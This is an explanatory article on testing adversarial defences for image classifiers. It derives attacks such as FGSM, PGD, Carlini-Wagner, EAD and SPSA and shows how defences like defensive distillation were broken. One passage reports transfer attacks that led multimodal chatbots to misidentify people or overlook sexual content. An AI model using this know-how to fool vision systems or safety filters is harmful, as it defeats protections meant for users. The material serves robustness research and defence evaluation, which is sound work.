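# Evaluating adversarial defences against strong attacks on image classifiers

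## What does it mean to test a defence against adversarial images?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers who study classifier security mostly use three public collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Neural networks do well on all three, but an attacker can make them mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. A picture deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a well-known ImageNet network mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

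An adversarial defence is a change to a network, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to keep its labels correct under attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks bypassed over 50 published defences. Defences are normally published with test results that look good, so it matters what those tests measure.

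### From pixels to a label

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is cat, the class with the largest probability. The network's confidence is that largest probability. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so here cat has a margin of 2 and dog a margin of −2. An attacker who wants to change the label has to lower the margin of the true class below zero. The decision boundary is the set of images where that margin is zero.

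High confidence does not show that a label is correct. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked an MNIST network, which mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### What counts as a small change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial image. If the classifier labels an image x correctly, a second image x′ is adversarial when the classifier gives it a different label, its distance from x is at most the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), and it is still a legal image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

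That definition describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call targeted attacks strictly harder and, especially for ImageNet, more meaningful. With ImageNet's thousand classes, an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the classifier mistake one breed of dog for another. Some attacks also let the attacker set a confidence parameter κ (kappa), which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as the minimum margin by which the wrong class must outscore the others.

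Distance needs a definition too. Write δ for the list of changes, one number per pixel and colour channel. Nearly all the literature measures δ with a p-norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, called the L-infinity norm. If an attacker changes three values by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, the L1 norm is 0.06, the L2 norm is about 0.037 and the L-infinity norm is 0.03.

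The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every channel of every pixel by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128.

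Budgets in different norms can't be converted directly into one another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same images. But that L2 budget would also let the attacker shift a single value by half its range, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. Notation and scaling also differ between papers. Athalye and colleagues write 0.031 for roughly the same L-infinity budget and divide their L2 distances by the number of pixels, while Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need to check the norm and the scale before comparing two results.

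None of these norms matches human vision very well, and real attackers need not respect them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this setting is highly limited. They argue for keeping it because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, although withstanding bounded changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand those attacks.

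### How many small changes add up

A classifier simple enough to work through by hand helps explain how a 3% change to an image can switch its predicted label from dog to cat.

A linear classifier that labels images as dog or cat multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image by a weight and adds up the products. The label is dog if the total is positive and cat if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and one photograph has a total of +1.0. With two classes, softmax turns a total s into a dog probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is 73% for this photograph.

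Now the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes that no value is too close to black or white to move that far.) Each change lowers the total by only 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. After 638 changes, the total drops below zero and the label flips. After all 3,072, the total has fallen by 4.82 to −3.82, and the classifier assigns a 98% probability to cat.

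Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.09. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still be very vulnerable to an attacker, so passing a test with random noise is little evidence of security.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that if the average size of a weight is m and the image has n values, the attacker can move the total by εmn. This shift grows with the size of the image even when the budget ε stays fixed. They tested the attack on a linear model, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a budget of 0.25, far above 8/255, and justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink.

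They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their parts behave in largely linear ways. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a deep network is linear in the region around an image, and found instead that the path to an adversarial image crosses many separate linear pieces. The arithmetic of the dog and the cat still explains how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. The finding also suggests that an attacker who computes the best direction only at the starting image will soon be following an outdated one.

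### One step or many

An attacker can use the weights of a linear classifier to work out which way to change each pixel, but needs the gradient for a deep network. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, which is higher when the network with weights θ does worse on image x with true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The attacker computes how L changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase L, keeping the weights fixed, whereas training computes how L changes with the weights and adjusts them to reduce it.

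The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and every pixel then moves by the full budget. This is the best attack within an L-infinity budget on a linear classifier with two classes, but on a deep network it is a guess that is quick to compute. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step, since the attacker now wants the loss for that label to fall.

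Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap by many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 for CIFAR-10. With these settings, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can rise to at most 128. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, say 125. Two upward steps take the value to 127 and then 129, and projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value comes down again. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make such corrections. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and keep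 the best result.

### What the attacker knows

A defence's accuracy under attack means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes to the image. Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access, as an example of a complete claim. Anyone can try to refute such a claim, but they have to stay within its terms. An adversarial image that exceeds the stated budget may show that a defence is of little practical use, but it does not contradict the designers' claim.

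White-box access means that the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws themselves. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is public. Under this rule, a defence may rely on the secrecy of fresh random draws but not on the secrecy of its design.

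In a black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images and read the output probabilities, some see only the final label, and some have a limited number of tries. An attacker can also make adversarial images using a different model and try them on the target model. This is called a transfer attack, and it works more often than one might expect.

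Adversarial images made on public models also work on current commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on public CLIP models, which link pictures to text. They then sent the resulting images to chatbots that accept pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing those systems' weights or architecture. In hundreds of attempts to make the chatbots misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The attack on these systems' vision is the same as on an image classifier, although they don't choose from a fixed list of labels.

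Robustness in the white-box setting implies robustness in the black-box setting, but not the reverse, so there is good reason to test with full access even when real attackers would not have it. With full access, a standard attack with default settings may still fail because of problems that a competent attacker would quickly fix. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

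### The kinds of defence

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to alter images during training, and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. Input transformation changes every image before classification, for example by rounding its pixel values, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Randomisation adds chance to the image or the network so that the attacker can't predict the exact computation. Detection is meant to identify adversarial images and reject them. Purification passes the image through another model, often one that can generate realistic images, and classifies the cleaned copy. Designers often combine several of these defences.

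### What a failed attack proves

The standard score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term "robust accuracy" and defines it as accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed step size. Because the definition includes an attack, the score depends on which attack the tester chose.

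Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained one CIFAR-10 network and attacked it in several ways, always changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, transferred from a copy without adversarial training | 85.6% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
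| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network did not change between the rows. A designer who stopped at the second row could have announced a nearly perfect defence.

Call a test image safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no adversarial image exists within the budget. Every safe image survives every attack, but an unsafe image may also survive if the attack fails to find an adversarial image that exists. Measured robust accuracy, the share of images that survive, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share that are safe, and may be much higher. A stronger attack can lower this upper bound, but only a mathematical proof, available for some defences, can give a lower bound.

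Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Simple reasoning can sometimes show that an upper bound on a defence's accuracy is far too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which was based only on FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier has to give all those squares the same label, so with ten equally common classes it will be right 10% of the time.

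More often, exposing a weak defence takes a better attack. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and counted the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeded. They tested 49 models from published papers, leaving aside defences that use randomness, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but thirteen models lost more than ten percentage points, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

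AutoAttack became a standard test, but like other attacks, it gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give the classifier extra "dummy" classes. AutoAttack counts an attempt as successful once the top class differs from the true one. The study found that this criterion severely overestimates the robustness of these defences, and that an attack with a different objective was needed to reveal the error.

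## What makes an attack weak or strong?

Whether an attack finds an existing adversarial image within the budget depends on the number of steps and restarts, the step size, the loss it optimises and how well it fits the defence. The budget and the margin by which the wrong class must win instead determine what counts as success. People call an attack "strong" for any of these reasons, so it helps to consider them separately.

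### Steps, step size and restarts

Extra steps matter most in targeted attacks. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) attacked undefended networks with one gradient step and then with ten, looking for the smallest L-infinity budget that produced a chosen wrong label. One step produced that label at some budget for 42.5% of MNIST digits, 52.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 3% of ImageNet images. Ten steps produced it for every image in all three datasets. Because single-step targeted attacks failed on 97% of ImageNet images without any defence, a defence that stops 97% of them has done no better than no defence.

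The steps also have to be the right size. If the budget is 8 and the attacker takes 20 steps of 0.1, no pixel can move by more than 2, so three quarters of the budget goes unused. Steps of 16 would move each pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, and the search could never settle on a value in between.

Restarts help because gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small move makes the result worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner suggest running the search from several random points around the original image, no further from it than the closest adversarial image found so far.

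### Deriving the Carlini-Wagner attack

More steps and restarts achieve little if the attacker follows a poor loss. Carlini and Wagner built theirs from a plain statement of the problem, which is to find the smallest change δ that makes the network assign a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² such that x + δ has the label t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1

Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the label. The label stays constant until the image crosses the decision boundary and then jumps, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that falls to zero or below exactly when the label becomes t. Writing Z(x)ᵢ for the logit of class i, one such function is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. They then moved f into the quantity to be minimised:

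minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to lowering f relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image almost unchanged. If it is too large, the search follows whichever direction lowers f fastest and changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. The right value varies from image to image, so the attacker finds it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps for each.

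The limits on pixel values remain. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel of the altered image x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w instead. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The complete attack is:

minimise over w: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Image files store only whole-number pixel values, so the attacker must round the altered image at the end. The changes are so small that rounding can undo some of them. Carlini and Wagner repaired the affected images by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and report that this never failed.

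### The loss at κ = 0 and κ = 20

The last term of f is the confidence parameter κ, which limits how low the loss can go. In this example, the attacker starts with the photograph from the previous section, which has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, and wants the classifier to label it dog. The table shows how f changes during an invented search.

| Point in the search | Cat | Dog | Fox | f at κ = 0 | f at κ = 20 |
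|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Just past the boundary | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Well past the boundary | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Dog leads by 20 | −3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the dog score equals the cat score. After that, only the distance term can improve, so the optimiser moves back towards the original photograph and finishes almost exactly on the boundary. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the dog score is 20 higher than the cat score. Softmax gives dog a probability of 59% in the second row and more than 99.9999% in the last.

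Because κ is measured in logits, its meaning depends on the network. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 would leave its predicted labels unchanged but turn a margin of 0.2 into a margin of 20. A reported κ therefore means little unless the reader knows how large the network's margins usually are.

### EAD and the L1 penalty

Chen and colleagues kept the same f and added a penalty on the L1 norm, weighted by a constant β:

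minimise c · f(x′) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

EAD is short for elastic-net attack, after the statistical name for a mix of L1 and L2 penalties. With β = 0 it reduces to the Carlini-Wagner problem. The L2 term shrinks each change in proportion to its size, so it has little effect on very small changes and leaves many of them in the image. The L1 term shrinks changes of every size by the same amount, which removes those that contribute little. As a result, the attacker alters fewer pixels by larger amounts.

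Chen and colleagues first tried the tanh substitution, but raising β then hardly affected the result, so they replaced it with a shrinkage step. After each gradient step on the other two terms, the attacker restores every value that differs from the original image by at most β and moves every other value β closer to the original. With β = 0.001, a change of 0.0008 disappears and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.049.

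EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded on every test image against undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner images had an average L1 distance of 13.6, an L2 distance of 0.39 and an L-infinity distance of 0.044. When EAD kept the result with the smallest L1 norm, the averages were 6.1, 0.61 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L-infinity distances are not enough to judge robustness. This is a fair warning against testing in only one norm, but a typical EAD image cannot refute a claim made under the common L-infinity budget of 8/255, because 0.17 is more than five times that budget.

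### The smallest change or the largest margin

Both attacks, run with κ = 0, are minimum-distance attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, call it a misconception that adversarial images should have minimal changes. They trace it to the early work on deep networks, which looked for tiny changes in order to understand why the networks were unstable and wasn't meant as a security test. An attacker who can change an image by a certain amount has no reason to use less, and can spend the remainder on making the wrong label more secure. With y for the true class, their version of the problem is:

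maximise maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ᵧ such that x′ is within distance ε of x and every pixel is legal

Here the attacker tries to increase the margin within a fixed distance limit, whereas a minimum-distance attacker tries to find the smallest distance that achieves a fixed margin. PGD on a margin loss solves the problem of Biggio and Roli directly. Each gradient step increases the wrong class's lead, and projection keeps the image within the budget. The search continues past the decision boundary, so after finding an image on which the wrong class leads by 3, it still looks for one with a larger lead.

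Biggio and Roli recommend running such an attack at a series of budgets and plotting the accuracy at each. One of their examples is the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which had learned to recognise 28 household objects. As a defence, the system rejected any image whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. This helped only against small changes, so a test at one small budget would have missed its failure under larger ones. With larger changes, the features of a laundry detergent image became indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker had chosen, although the image still looked nothing like that class.

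They also argue that minimum-distance attacks can only support statements about the average change an attacker needs, which is true if the tester reports only an average. A tester who records the smallest distance found for each image can count how many of those distances fall within any given budget, and so plot the same kind of curve. The difference that remains is that a minimum-distance image sits on the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance may restore the correct label.

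Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack also produces large margins, but unlike PGD under a budget, this attack has no limit on distance, so it can reach a larger margin by changing the image more. A success at κ = 40 shows that an image with that margin exists, but the image may be far outside the budget in the defender's claim. To test the claim, the tester has to either measure each image's distance and discard those over the budget, or fix the budget first and see what margin PGD can reach.

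### When the softmax saturates

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the attack's objective function, f, on 1,000 MNIST attacks. Two of them subtract the target's score from the largest other score, one using logits and the other using softmax probabilities. With a random target, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 44% of the time. With the hardest target for each image, the figures were 100% and 18%. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with a random target its adversarial images were about 25% further from the originals than the logit version's.

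The arithmetic of the softmax accounts for much of this. In an untargeted attack on cross-entropy, the gradient for each logit is the probability of that class, minus one for the true class:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class, and pᵢ otherwise

For the cat photograph, this gives −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, so the attacker learns to lower the cat logit and raise the other two. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 400, 200 and 100. The exact probability of dog is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use. The computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the softmax has saturated and all three gradients are exactly zero.

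FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they still work when the gradient is tiny, but a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. The exact gradient of a targeted attack does not vanish in this way, but many programs compute the target's probability before taking its logarithm, and rounding turns that probability into zero. A margin loss, such as the cat logit minus the dog logit, avoids the softmax. Its gradient is +1 with respect to the cat logit and −1 with respect to the dog logit, however large the logits are.

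Even before the softmax saturates completely, it complicates the search for c, the constant that balances distance against the loss. Carlini and Wagner found that, with a loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial image than at the original. No single c can balance the two terms when the loss gradient changes that much between the two images.

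Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 does not change its predicted labels, so every adversarial image remains adversarial. Some attacks would fail completely even though the classifier would be no safer.

### Defensive distillation

One of the best-known early defences had much the same effect, although its designers did not intend it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). In ordinary distillation, a small network learns to imitate the probabilities of a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T:

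pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. At T = 100, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give about 34%, 33% and 33%. The designer trains the first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. An untidy 7, for example, might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. The second network then learns from these soft labels at the same temperature. To classify new images, the designer sets the second network's temperature back to 1. The soft labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial images were thought to lie.

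Defensive distillation initially looked excellent. Its designers tested it with their own attack, which alters a few pixels at a time. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel then argued in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also holds when the attacker has an L-infinity budget.

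The temperature explains these results. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. At test time the logits are still large, but the softmax no longer divides them. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, where the softmax was saturated on nearly every image.

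Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again when they computed the gradients. They also made two small changes to how the original attack chooses pixels. The attack's targeted success rate on MNIST rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 4.7% of pixels altered. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but they note that this comparison is not quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

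The full Carlini-Wagner attack needs no such repair, because its loss uses the logits. Carlini and Wagner ran versions of it for L2, for L-infinity and for the number of altered pixels, and each succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried against distilled networks. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, though their measurements are slightly more favourable than that. With a random target, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. With the easiest wrong class, however, the average on CIFAR-10 was 0.36, which is within the L2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same images. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, Carlini and Wagner found practically no correlation on MNIST between temperature and the distance their attack needed (−0.05).

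Saturation doesn't explain everything, because FGSM still fails when the logits are divided by T. Carlini and Wagner say they don't know why. However, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler attacks, older than Carlini and Wagner's, also get past the defence.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network at increasing values of κ and tested them on the distilled one. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, nearly all such images transferred once κ reached about 20. The distilled network required a higher κ, but at κ = 40 it misclassified all of them. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at about 88% success, also at κ = 40, and EAD reached nearly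 99% at κ = 50. A ten-step gradient attack, which has no κ, stayed below 2%. The gap between 100% and 88% remains unexplained, but either figure shows that the defence fails, despite its reported attack success rate of 0.5%. None of these transfer attacks had a fixed budget, so they do not give a robust accuracy at any particular ε.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could by then evade the original defence. They blamed gradient masking, where the defence destroys the gradients an attacker relies on without reducing the model's errors, and proposed a modified version.

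### Measured risk and true risk

The designers of defensive distillation reported real numbers, but the numbers described particular attacks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this into a general argument. Let ℓ be the loss on one image, and let A(x) be the image that an attack A returns when it starts from x. The true adversarial risk L and the risk L̂ that a test measures are then:

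L = average over images of the largest ℓ(x′, y) within the budget

L̂ = average over images of ℓ(A(x), y)

L̂ is never larger than L, and Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. A designer can lower L̂ by making the classifier correct on more of the nearby images or by making the images it misclassifies harder for the attack to find, and the published score looks the same in both cases. Researchers who keep the defences with the best scores may therefore end up selecting for obscurity.

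The ranking of defences can also change with the attack. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the training method MMA performed best against some attacks on several datasets. Under AutoAttack, which gave the lowest accuracy in every case, MMA scored 5.9 to 12.2 points below the method the paper proposes.

To estimate how large the obscurity of existing defences was, Uesato and colleagues needed an attack that works without gradients. They used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. The attacker picks a random direction v in which every entry is +1 or −1, runs the classifier on two copies of the image shifted slightly along v and against it, and uses the difference in loss to estimate the slope:

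g = v · ( f(x + hv) − f(x − hv) ) / 2h

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the loss is 3x₁ − x₂. The direction (+1, +1) gives the estimate (2, 2), and the direction (+1, −1) gives (4, −4). Their average, (3, −1), is the exact gradient. Real losses are not so simple, so Uesato and colleagues averaged the estimates from 8,192 directions before each step. They fixed an L-infinity budget and ran the attack for up to 100 steps, stopping early if the wrong class led by a margin of 5.

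SPSA can be a weak attack when it averages too few directions per step. On an undefended ImageNet network, it left 29% of images correctly classified with 256 directions, 2% with 2,048 and none with 8,192. A tester who used fewer directions to save computation could have overestimated the network's robustness.

Uesato and colleagues then re-tested five published defences. The budgets in the table are on the scale from 0 to 255.

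| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the image | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, which moves pixels towards values a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| A network trained to remove adversarial changes | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | PGD through both networks |
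| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over random draws |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The evaluation used 1,000 images for each defence except PixelDefend. It used only 100 for PixelDefend because attacking it was so slow, so the 10% figure for that defence is rough.

Only JPEG compression and PixelDefend needed SPSA to break them. The network that removes adversarial changes has usable gradients, and it had won a competition against attackers who didn't know which defence they faced. Its designers had tested it with adversarial images computed against the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on this network and the classifier combined. Their attack was stronger because it used knowledge of the defence. For random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random resizings, a technique called expectation over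 transformation (EOT).

An attack on a defence that rejects suspicious images needs a different loss. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that uses a generative model to flag unlikely images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. They then added a penalty for unlikely images to the attack's loss, to produce images that were both misclassified and likely. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

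A classifier can seem secure only because the attack used to test it was poorly suited to it, and researchers were making this mistake before most work on deep networks. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack its designers could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files. The designers credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. When Biggio, Roli and others instead followed the gradient of nonlinear classifiers, they found these easy to evade too.

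Adversarial training was the only defence in the table that held up. SPSA was weaker than PGD against it, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same comparison to check another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. PGD should be the stronger attack when gradients are sound, because it can compute them exactly, while SPSA only estimates them. If SPSA does clearly better than PGD, the tester has good reason to suspect a problem with the gradients.

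## Why do high-confidence attacks defeat defences that stop weaker ones?

Many of the defences that better losses and SPSA broke had only made adversarial images harder to find. Other defences rely on adversarial images being fragile once found. They disturb each image slightly before classifying it, for example by adding noise or compressing it, which often restores the correct label. This works very well against attacks that look for the smallest change, but mostly fails against attacks that aim for a large margin. Much of the difference arises because the smallest change leaves an image just across the classifier's decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can move it back, whereas a large-margin attack places the image further from the boundary.

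### Noise against a margin

Take a linear classifier with two classes, like the one that labels images as dog or cat. An attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that cat leads by a margin m. The defender now adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. This shifts the classifier's total by a random amount, which is also Gaussian and has standard deviation s = σ‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights. The label flips back to dog if the noise happens to push the total more than m in the right direction:

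P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The table gives this probability for three adversarial images and one clean image at two noise levels.

| Image | Margin of its current label | Label flips at s = 2 | Label flips at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, minimum-distance | 0.1 | 48% | 50% |
| Adversarial, moderate confidence | 4 | 2.3% | 34% |
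| Adversarial, high confidence | 10 | almost never | 16% |
| Clean | 6 | 0.1% | 27% |

With s = 2, the noise restores the label of the minimum-distance image in almost half of all draws and almost never flips the clean image. The same noise has practically no effect on the image with a margin of 10. Raising s to 10 flips that image in 16% of draws, but it also flips the clean image in 27%. For a given s, the chance of a flip depends only on the margin, not on whether the label is right. Once an adversarial image has a larger margin than a typical clean image, any noise that could restore its label is more likely to flip the clean image's label.

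The attacker can also increase the margin with much smaller pixel changes than the defender needs to add comparable noise to the total. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, the attack moved the total by 4.82, while random noise of the same size moved it by only about 0.09. To reach even s = 2 with that classifier, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure most of the picture.

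### Where deep networks depart from the linear model

Dividing both m and s by the size of the weights turns the ratio m/s into d/σ, where d is the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to predict how far a clean image is from its nearest error. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then for a linear model:

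d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% implies that the boundary is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues then checked the formula on deep networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. Results for single images can also differ a lot from the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the formula put the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error with a different label at 0.024.

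These measurements concern noise around clean images, but a defender has to deal with noise around adversarial images, where the linear model fails. It predicts that as long as the wrong class leads at all, the chance that noise flips the label, Φ(−m/s), stays below one half, however strong the noise is. A majority vote over enough noisy copies would therefore always return the attacker's label.

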